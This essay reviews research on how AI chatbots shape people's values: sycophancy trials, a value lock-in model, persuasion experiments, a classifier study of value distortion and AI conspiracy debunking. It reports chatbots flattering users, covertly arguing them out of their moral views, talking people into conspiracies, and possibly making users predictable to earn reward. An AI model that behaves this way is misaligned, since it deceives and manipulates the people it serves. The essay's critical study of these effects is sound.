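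In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then talked to one of the two chatbots. Those who got the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). In this way, an assistant could keep Maya from calling her friend.

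The fourth study lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, in which easy approval might harm them. The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot (d) | Statistically significant |
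|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the chatbot | 0.19 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

By the end of the study, people were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the sycophantic chatbot as from people close to them. Satisfaction with social life averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. These effects are small, but they appeared within three weeks, using a chatbot that remembered nothing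 between conversations.

Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the chatbot raised the standard of comparison. People didn't see less of their friends or feel less understood by them. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. This is weaker evidence than the fall itself, because something else may have affected both how well people felt understood and how satisfied they were.

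The challenging chatbot questioned people's views and offered counterarguments. Its users felt less understood than users of the sycophantic one, found the conversations less helpful, felt worse afterwards and were less inclined to act on the advice. They were also less certain of their own views, while users of the neutral chatbot were about as certain as users of the sycophantic one. So in this trial too, challenge lowered people's certainty more clearly than affirmation raised it. General well-being over the three weeks was about the same whichever chatbot people had, so the challenge did no detectable emotional harm.

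People were more willing to follow the sycophantic chatbot's advice, which is a concern because that advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others. But people who are inclined to follow advice may not act on it. Advice to neglect sleep, for example, is easier to accept on a screen than when tired the next morning.

### A random student and a supportive chatbot

All these experiments compare chatbots with each other or with nothing. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li compared a chatbot with a person. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot named Sam, or wrote a short daily journal entry. Li had expected Sam to help about as much as the other student, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing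 loneliness* (2026).

Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam, the chatbot, worked no better than keeping a journal. Yet Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that Sam's messages showed more empathy and engagement than the students' did, and that people felt better right after texting either Sam or a student.

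One possible reason is that students showed much less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. A student partner had bad days too, and the other student had to respond to them. A third of the student pairs exchanged contact details at the end, while very few people kept talking to Sam. If some of those pairs became friends, they came to care about someone new, which is a change in what they value. But the trial was about loneliness and didn't follow the pairs to find out.

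The other student was an independent agent, whereas Sam's developers had built it to please, but the two also differed in many other ways. The students had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and a fellow student can invite you to a party. Most participants weren't very lonely at the start. The trial is good evidence that constant support can't replace company, but it doesn't show that Sam fell short because it lacked independence.

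### Whether people want to be flattered

If people prefer sycophantic assistants, companies have a reason to sell them, as Perry fears. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the adviser. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which, then asked which they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

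However, people don't seem to want ever more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with versions of GPT-5.4-mini that had been given different instructions. The two sycophantic versions pleased people no more than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users most of the time on standard tests.

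The version instructed to put accuracy first pleased people least. Although it was also instructed to be respectful, they gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the assistant expressed it, and a developer would need to know which before trying to make an honest assistant popular.

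These findings fit together if people dislike opposition more than they enjoy extra praise. Companies would then have little reason to make assistants either more or less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time.

### In defense of affirmation

Affirmation is sometimes correct. Someone leaving a violent partner may need to hear that she is right, and an assistant that made her less sure could do great harm. Willingness to apologize is good only when an apology is due. In Cheng and colleagues' imagined conflicts, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, but in the live chats nobody had heard the other side, so some participants who became less willing to apologize may not have owed an apology.

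Others need support before they can use criticism. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments, and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies and were comforted by them. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't try to eliminate agreeableness altogether. But users in these discussions warned that isolated people were the most likely to become dependent on a chatbot's approval, and some feared that chatbots would encourage people to cut off friends who were trying to help.

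The American psychologist Carl Rogers gave the best-known argument that acceptance helps people change. In the 1950s, he proposed that therapy works partly through "unconditional positive regard", in which the therapist accepts the client whatever the client says or feels. Rogers thought that people who expect judgment hide parts of their experience from themselves, but can face those parts once they no longer have to defend themselves. Maya might admit that she has always envied her brother, and that the loan gave her a respectable reason to be angry, but only to someone who wouldn't think less of her for it.

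Rogers defended accepting the person, which is different from endorsing what the person does. A therapist can accept that Maya hates her brother without agreeing that he is a thief. Rogers also thought the therapist had to be genuine and not put on a professional front. An assistant that calls every user's behavior reasonable is endorsing the behavior, and it probably isn't being genuine either. His argument supports an assistant that is always warm toward Maya but whose opinion of her conduct depends on what she does. Compton and Nagendran could accept such an assistant too.

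Some evidence from close relationships supports Rogers's idea. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people become more intellectually humble when they feel a partner understands and cares about them. They tested whether a sycophantic chatbot had the same benefit and didn't find one, even though users felt increasingly well understood. With roughly 340 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one. Perhaps feeling understood opens people's minds only when it comes from someone who could have disagreed, or perhaps the chatbot canceled the benefit by telling users they were right. Testing an equally warm chatbot that didn't say whether users were right would help separate these explanations.

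### From one verdict to a lasting value

None of these experiments measured lasting value change. Cheng and colleagues asked people about one conflict just after they discussed it, and Rathje and colleagues asked about political attitudes around the time of a short conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices made within minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but mainly asked how they felt about their relationships and where they would go for advice.

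Suppose an assistant tells Maya that she is right in twenty quarrels over a year. She may forget each verdict within days, or she may conclude that people who complain about her are unreasonable and start to treat everyone accordingly. Only the second would be a change in her values. Teng and colleagues found that chatbots could shift moral ratings for at least two weeks, so a lasting effect is plausible. But repeated affirmation might work differently from the conversations in that experiment. Researchers could test this by giving people new conflicts months later, with different opponents and no chatbot, and checking whether those who had received constant approval judged themselves more leniently than they judged others.

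After their live chats, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study learned that the researchers had chosen the chatbot's stance. The researchers could then have asked whether participants still felt they were in the right.

Ibrahim and colleagues nearly had a way to detect changes that affirmation prevents. Everyone in their third study had named a confidant, so they could have messaged participants a week later to ask whether they had spoken to that person after all, and whether anything they heard had changed their mind.

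## How personalized assistants move people's values

An assistant could stop flattering Maya, tell her frankly when she was wrong, and still affect what she comes to value. It might hold her values in place by steering her back to the ones it recorded when she first used it, narrow what she weighs by bringing up only some of the considerations that matter, or push her toward values that somebody else had chosen. The evidence that assistants can hold people's values in place comes mostly from a mathematical model. Researchers have tested pushing, and something close to narrowing, on real people, but with chatbots that knew very little about them.

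### Holding values in place

George's assistant recommended hobbies based on what he already liked. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what might happen if everybody had an assistant like that while the world kept changing. They simulate 1,000 people, so their results show what follows from the model's assumptions, not how real people behave.

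In the model, V stands for what a person values and M for the assistant's record of it. E stands for the values that would serve the person best in their present circumstances. At each step, people learn from experience and move a fraction w of the way from V to E. They also move a fraction α of the way toward M, because they rely on an assistant that treats its record as a guide to what they want. Meanwhile, the assistant updates the record by moving M a fraction λ of the way toward V. Leaving out random variation and the influence of friends, this gives

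V<sub>next</sub> = V + w(E − V) + α(M − V)

M<sub>next</sub> = M + λ(V − M)

Suppose Maya rates the importance of repaying family debts at 8 out of 10, and her assistant has recorded this correctly. Then she loses her job and has to borrow from a cousin, which would eventually lower her rating to 3. At first the assistant has no effect on her rating, because its record is still accurate. But after one step her rating is 7.75, the record is out of date, and the assistant starts to pull her rating back toward 8.

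The table uses Tomašev and colleagues' default settings, w = 0.05 and α = 0.1. The last column covers a different case, where circumstances keep changing at a steady pace and Maya is always somewhat behind them.

| Share of the gap the assistant closes at each step (λ) | Steps until Maya is halfway to 3 | Her lag behind steady change, relative to having no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 14 | 1 |
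| 50% | 17 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 25 | 2 |
| 1% | 104 | 11 |

An assistant that updates quickly hardly slows her down, but one that updates very slowly makes her take about seven times as long. The lag in the last column grows by a factor of 1 + α/λ, so an assistant with more influence has to update faster to do the same harm. A step has no fixed length, so we can't convert these figures into months.

Researchers usually call this danger value lock-in, but in these equations it is a delay. If Maya learns anything from experience and her circumstances then stay the same, she eventually gets to 3, and the assistant's record comes to match her values. The delay can be very long, though. In one simulation, people whose assistants had a strong influence (α = 0.5) were still badly adapted to a sudden change 120 steps later, when the run ended. People whose assistants had a weaker influence (α = 0.1) recovered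 quickly. The first group kept using their assistants throughout, because people in the model trust an assistant that matches their own values, even when neither still matches the world.

The delay could also slow down society as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues try letting E depend partly on what people value, as when laws follow public opinion. If institutions respond to the public as fast as people learn from experience, circumstances without assistants would change at half the pace that outside events alone would set. With assistants at the default level of influence, circumstances would change at a third of that pace if the assistants close 10% of the gap at each step, and at a twelfth if they close 1%.

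Tomašev and colleagues expect that making assistants update faster, the obvious remedy, could make the system swing back and forth. A fast-updating assistant might also mistake a mood for a value. If it took Maya's fury after the birthday party as her considered view, it would start helping her act on it that night. The paper also tests assistants that reduce their influence when a person is far from E. This works well in a simulation, where the programmer knows E, but a real assistant would have to know what Maya ought to value, which she is trying to find out.

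The model also assumes that moving toward E is always good. As the paper acknowledges, circumstances can start to reward worse values, for example when a society stops protecting human rights. An assistant that held people to their old values might then help them.

### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

People can't judge the worth of some changes until after they have happened. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that change what you care about and that you can't know what they are like until you have had them. A standard example is having a first child. A prospective parent can read about the exhaustion and the love, but can't tell from their present feelings how much they will value their own child.

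Everything an assistant has recorded about Maya predates any such experience. Tomašev and colleagues argue that relying on this record gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones. They contrast this with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people should decide by a weighted combination of what their past, present and future selves value. Pettigrew's idea is attractive, but an assistant could hardly apply it to parenthood, since that would require knowing in advance how parenthood would change Maya.

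Independent people face Paul's problem too. Maya's friend can't know what motherhood would be like for Maya, and an assistant could draw on far more parents' accounts than the friend has heard. But the friend may hand her a baby to hold, or take her to a concert, without first predicting that she will enjoy it. Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience partly to discover who they will become. Developers could allow for this by having assistants sometimes suggest things that have no basis in the user's record.

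### Narrowing what people weigh

When people ask an assistant what to consider in a decision, it selects which considerations to mention, even if it recommends nothing. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether such conversations change which values people put first. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes where they live now. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their values.

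Of the 200 participants, 150 discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before advising on it. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 participants read an AI-written summary of considerations that the dilemma already contained.

Rahman and colleagues measured how much people prioritized personal values, such as achievement and independence, over social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Compared with those who only read, people who talked to a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points toward personal values on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of this shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power rather than lower ratings for care for others. The three chatbots had similar effects. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which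 everyone handled without AI.

Such a brief shift isn't a value change in the sense used here, though Maya could message her brother while it lasted. The shift also only loosely counts as a narrowing. The participants' value rankings didn't become detectably more alike, and the chatbots had no stored information about anyone. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading and could cover points the summary left out. Talking the dilemma over with another person might have had the same effect.

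Memory could make narrowing more likely, because an assistant could see which considerations a user has responded to before. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested several models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this context, and a stored user profile was associated with the largest increases, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also reflected the user's outlook more, but only when they could infer it accurately. The researchers measured only the models' answers, so we still don't know whether memory narrows users' values.

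An experiment on Facebook gives some reason to doubt that showing people less like-minded content would change their political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues studied more than 23,000 American users around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, they cut the content that some of these users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility toward the other side and ideological extremity.

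Three months with fewer like-minded posts should probably have loosened people's views a little if those posts had been holding them in place. But many of the users presumably had settled politics, and they still saw plenty of posts from their own side. A news feed also can't answer a reader's objections or write something new for one person. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, conversation moved people more than reading did, so the findings on feeds may not apply to assistants.

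Other people can narrow values too. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, friends pull each other toward their average. If two groups in different circumstances have very strong ties, both end up with average values that suit neither. The same can happen to groups with weak ties if every assistant also pulls its user toward the same set of values chosen by the developer.

### Pushing values in a chosen direction

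An assistant that tries to persuade people toward a company's target may be more effective if it knows them. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic demographic details about people, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. An assistant can also influence people without anyone intending it to. A system rewarded for predicting what users want may get more reward by making users more predictable.

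The experiment by Teng and colleagues is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can shift people's moral judgments and that the change can last. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each event, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of these conversations, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change their rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

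| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed toward strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed toward leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, which makes these numbers harder to interpret. Unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate an event again, and unusually low ones tend to rise, because the first rating was partly due to chance. This regression to the mean would look the same after two weeks. The neutral conversations don't rule it out by themselves, because their average combines high and low ratings that would move in opposite directions. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. A future experiment could avoid the problem by randomizing the direction of the push.

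Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since someone can realize that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it. Teng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people's conformity to others' opinions faded within three days, and suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human persuasion. But learning what other people think is different from hearing five minutes of argument, and this experiment had no human persuaders for comparison.

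If the effect is real, people's values can change for at least two weeks without an independent person taking part. The change was modest. Participants rated the same eight events each time, so we can't tell whether someone who came to judge the manager less harshly would also be more lenient toward an official who hired a friend. Their views on how severely to punish the people in the events changed much less consistently.

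The chatbot's position depended entirely on the participant's. It would have condemned the manager when talking to someone who rated the promotion at 4, and excused him when talking to someone who rated it at 6. Participants couldn't steer the process because they didn't know the chatbot had a goal. The change therefore fails Ammann's test of self-determination. Participants may have heard some good reasons, but the chatbot had instructions to argue only against their side. At the two-week follow-up they only rated the events again, so we don't know whether they would have stood by their new ratings after learning how the chatbot worked.

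The same conversations might have been healthy if the researchers had told people at the start that the chatbot would argue against whatever they thought. Persuasion by AI is also not always harmful. Tomašev and colleagues mention an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Those were factual beliefs, but someone who stops believing that their neighbors are plotting against them may well start treating those neighbors differently.

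### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

An experiment can show that a chatbot can change people's values, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for such changes in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They had another AI model judge whether each conversation could distort the user's values and, where the potential was at least moderate, whether it did. A conversation had this potential if the user handed moral judgments to the assistant, for example by repeatedly asking whether they were a good person. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential.

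The classifier counted distortion as having actually happened only if the transcript contained evidence that the user had adopted a value because of the assistant and later regretted, disowned or felt uncomfortable about it for that reason. It counted as legitimate development if the user pushed back, thought the matter over and reached a view that felt like their own. The classifier's instructions give "I've decided" as a sign of legitimate development and "you convinced me" as a sign of distortion.

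This is a sensible attempt to respect users' own judgment, but a test based on regret would miss Elsa's conversion to the jazz cult. And an honest person says "you convinced me" after hearing a good argument.

Sharma and colleagues found no distorted values using this test. They found that 0.048% of conversations had distorted the user's beliefs about reality. In another 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, users had done something under the assistant's influence that they came to regret, such as sending a message it had drafted. People can take years to notice that their values have shifted, whereas they may regret a message within minutes.

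The team could check its classifiers of potential much better than its classifier of actual value distortion. For potential and related warning signs, they had the AI and one person rate the same 50 conversations on seven scales running from none to severe. The AI's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that always gave a rating of "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

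There were no positive examples of actual value distortion to check the classifier against, so we don't know how many cases it misses. If 100 conversations had distorted someone's values and the classifier had only a 1% chance of catching each one, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none.

The test is also designed to detect only pushing. The classifier is instructed not to count an assistant that merely validates value judgments the user already holds. An assistant could therefore pass if it kept Maya's values unchanged for twenty years, or if it mentioned only the considerations she already favored.

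Sharma and colleagues suggest that personalized models could reduce distortion by remembering what a user values. But in Tomašev and colleagues' model, an out-of-date memory holds people back. An assistant that remembered what Maya cared about in January could notice in June that she had moved away from it, perhaps because of the assistant's own advice. It couldn't tell from the record alone whether she had been misled or had learned something. It could show her the record and ask, though after six months of its advice she might also want to ask her friend.

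## Can built-in disagreement replace sincere disagreement?

The stranger on the train disagrees with Maya because he sees families differently, while her challenging assistant disagrees because somebody instructed it to. Psychologists call the stranger's disagreement sincere dissent, since he holds the view he argues for. The assistant's disagreement is designed friction, a term for disagreement, questions or delays that developers build into a system to make people reconsider. Mill preferred opponents who believed what they said, but he would accept a skillful devil's advocate. Whether Maya loses anything by relying on the assistant instead of a sincere opponent depends partly on whether people respond differently to the same argument when they know the speaker is playing a role.

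### The same arguments with and without sincerity

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this in two experiments published in 2001. Nemeth describes the first in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and all initially favored less than $150,000. The messages each participant saw were scripted. Two of the other members always seemed to agree with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award as a sincere opinion, or made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

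Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the view they already held, so an exercise meant to make them doubt themselves seems to have helped them defend that view.

A second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it mattered if the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the researchers typed in scripted objections. Some groups thought she was saying what she believed. The others knew she was playing devil's advocate, and either didn't know her own view, knew that she disagreed with her script,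 or knew that she agreed with it. Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. Only those who faced the apparently sincere dissenter came up with more solutions and more creative ones. A devil's advocate known to believe her own arguments did no better than the other two kinds.

That last result is surprising. Suppose Maya asks her friend to argue her brother's side, and the friend agrees with him. The friend would be saying what she thinks, yet the experiment suggests that Maya would benefit less than if the friend had spoken up unasked. Nemeth's explanation is that listeners can't tell whether role-players believe what they say, and that there is no point in trying to persuade someone to give up an assigned role.

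However, neither experiment included a sincere dissenter. The first used a computer script and the second an accomplice, so the benefit came from participants' belief that somebody disagreed with them. A chatbot could create the same belief by posing as a person with strong opinions, but someone who changed her values because of this pretense might well disown the change once she found out. That makes the pretense a poor way to bring about healthy value change. The experiments also measured thoughts and solutions during a single session, not whether anyone's values changed.

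*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by another team, reports a similar advantage for real disagreement. In the experiment, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. In some groups, everyone initially preferred the same option, while others contained a real minority. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. This seems to be partly because real disagreement made the groups less confident.

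*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) reports that past research found groups performed better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice and no built-in conflict. This is compatible with the other results, because a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition but worse than a real opponent. The two may also work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. The common tendency to keep investing in a failing choice was weaker in groups that had both real differences of opinion and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the devil's advocate procedure gave people who already had doubts a chance to voice them.

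Nemeth accepts one substitute for a dissenter. In Schlitz's interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, where someone spends several days writing a case against each decision to buy a stock and then answers questions about it. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to a real dissenter as a procedure can get. If she is right, Maya might learn more from spending a weekend writing her brother's side than from reading an assistant's version of it. But this is Nemeth's judgment of one firm's practice, and she doesn't cite an experiment that tested it.

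### Chatbots that argue, question and delay

Human devil's advocates may do badly partly because they don't try very hard. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* points out that they gain little from winning and can do their job while letting the majority refute them. A chatbot can argue as forcefully as its instructions require, without worrying that its colleagues will dislike it. In 2026, several teams tested chatbots and other AI tools designed to create friction, though only some measured whether people changed their minds.

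In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third of the students reflected alone on their work, a third followed written prompts about conflicts between the people the site would affect, and a third faced an AI agent that raised objections on behalf of those people in a deliberately adversarial tone. All the students then revised their drafts.

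| | Reflected alone | Followed written prompts | Faced the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added, average per student | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited, average per student | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas deleted, total for the group | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Students who reflected alone mostly added to what they had, while the agent got students to change it. One student had planned to give more weight to requests from the most active users, and the agent objected that the site could become a popularity contest. The student came close to reconsidering a value when they began to think of the site as a democratic system and deleted two features.

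But the written prompts did nearly as well, and the difference in edits between those two groups was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from being told to think about conflict, with or without an opponent. The students knew the objections came from an AI, and none faced a real resident, so the experiment doesn't show how sincere dissent would have compared. The session lasted about 90 minutes.

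Questions without information seem to help less. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 factual claims were true. People could ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles, and accuracy rose from 56% to 72% after advice. Plain statements of the key facts and step-by-step explanations both helped. Socratic questions didn't significantly improve accuracy, although people spent about 18 seconds longer on those claims than on claims with plain advice. People's favorite style, which surrounded the facts with distracting context, didn't significantly improve accuracy either. Each style was used for only five claims, so some of these differences may come from the claims themselves.

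This is a limited warning for the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers propose. Someone who doesn't know who founded a shoe company can't work it out by answering questions, but Maya has something to draw on when an assistant asks what she means by "family".

Other trials measured what chatbots with added friction were like to use. In Chen and Gero's *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people wrote short texts with an ordinary chatbot, with six obstructive ones, and with no chatbot. One obstructive chatbot replied only with questions, and another hid its answer unless the user held down four keys at once. People felt that the writing was more their own with all six than with the ordinary chatbot. They later recalled about 78% of what they had written with the questioning chatbot, compared with 38% with the ordinary one. But writing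 with each of the six took longer on average than writing without any help, and Chen and Gero didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

*Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026) draws on what six designers said while working with an AI tool that sometimes hid every second word, revealed its answer slowly or replied in metaphors. One designer found the metaphors liberating, while another called the friction annoying and wanted the tool to supply the ideas. A study of six people can suggest how reactions might differ, but this one doesn't show that friction improved anyone's judgment.

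### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that an artificial opponent can change minds is the research on conspiracy theories that Tomašev and colleagues cite. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers gave this account to the language model GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to change the person's mind over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else. The effects lasted at least two months.

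Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. People also became somewhat less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered.

The challenge was tailored, since the model answered each person's own reasons. A standard rebuttal might address evidence that a particular believer has never relied on. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments with 2,193 people to find out which part of the method made it effective. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. In other versions, the AI was instructed to inform people without trying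 to persuade them, or sent a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. The method still worked in all these cases, and became much weaker only when the AI had to persuade people without using evidence or arguments.

In these results, fitted challenge worked on people who knew the target, which answers one of the main worries about it, that it might work only on people who don't. The results also suggest that the AI didn't need to build a relationship or wear people down over many turns.

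Who delivers the argument also seems to matter little. According to Nautilus, the psychologist Annie Duke suggested that people gave way because they weren't dealing with a human. Boissin, Costello and Alonso tested this kind of explanation in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people. Some were told they were talking to an AI, while others thought it was a human expert. Belief fell by similar amounts in both groups. But the supposed expert was unseen, and people may find it harder to back down in front of someone they will see again, such as a brother-in-law.

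Later work has extended the method to newer and more hostile beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied it to theories about events that were still developing. Research published by ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, used it on antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are closer to people's values because prejudice may help sustain them. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a theory, in which an AI could also talk people into believing one. Facts persuaded people in the debunking experiments, but that doesn't protect someone who can't check whether what an AI presents as fact is true.

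Nemeth found that identical arguments lost their benefit when people knew the speaker was playing a part, but in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and his co-authors, announcing the AI's purpose made little difference. One likely reason is that conspiracy believers lacked evidence, which is equally good from any source. Nemeth's participants had to put a monetary value on somebody's pain. The scripted arguments couldn't settle the amount, so it may have mattered more whether the other person sincerely disagreed. The teams also measured different outcomes, with Nemeth counting thoughts and solutions and the conspiracy researchers measuring belief.

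If this explanation is right, an assistant could replace a sincere opponent fairly well when a disagreement is about public facts, and less well when it is about how much those facts should matter. The conspiracy experiments offer slight evidence for this, since belief fell by only about 6 points among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving people the same new facts and moral arguments from speakers they knew were either sincere or playing a part.

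### What an independent person brings

An independent person brings more than arguments and sincerity, and unexpected content is among the easiest of these other contributions to build. Han and Martelaro's agent raised every concern that the students reflecting alone did, and some that neither of the other groups thought of. But students couldn't learn from it how many residents shared a concern, or whether any did, and one student found some of its objections stereotypical. An assistant could give Maya a dozen reasons why a brother might call a loan a gift, but it couldn't identify which was her brother's.

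Developers can also build in contingent feedback, as Compton and Nagendran propose. But the assistant would still be predicting how Maya's brother would react, and only he can show her whether the prediction was right.

Conviction is harder, because nobody knows whether a language model believes anything the way the stranger does. But part of what makes conviction useful can be observed. Someone with a conviction gives the same opinion to different listeners, keeps it when they are displeased, and drops it when they offer a good enough reason. Developers could train a model to behave like this, and outsiders could test it by describing quarrels from both sides, as Naveed and Fain did. Such an assistant would be less of a role-player than one instructed to oppose whatever Maya says, and she would find it worth arguing with. If its developers settled its views without regard to her, those views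 would also be independent of her in the sense used here, though many other people would hear the same ones.

A stake in the outcome is harder to copy. Maya's brother may lose his sister, which gives him a reason to keep trying after she dismisses his first explanation. It also shows her how much the matter means to him. A developer could reward an assistant for reconciling them, but the assistant would then have a reason to use whatever persuades her, and it would lose nothing if the reconciliation later went badly. Having no stake sometimes helps, as it did when Barker mediated in families.

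For the reasons Darwall gives, no design can supply the brother's standing to complain, although an assistant can pass on his complaint.

People can also leave. If Maya is contemptuous for long enough, her friend may stop answering her calls, and knowing this gives Maya a reason to listen. Developers could program an assistant to end a conversation when a user behaves badly, but Maya could immediately open a new one. To have the same reason to listen, she would have to risk losing something she couldn't easily replace, and a company has little reason to impose that on its customers.

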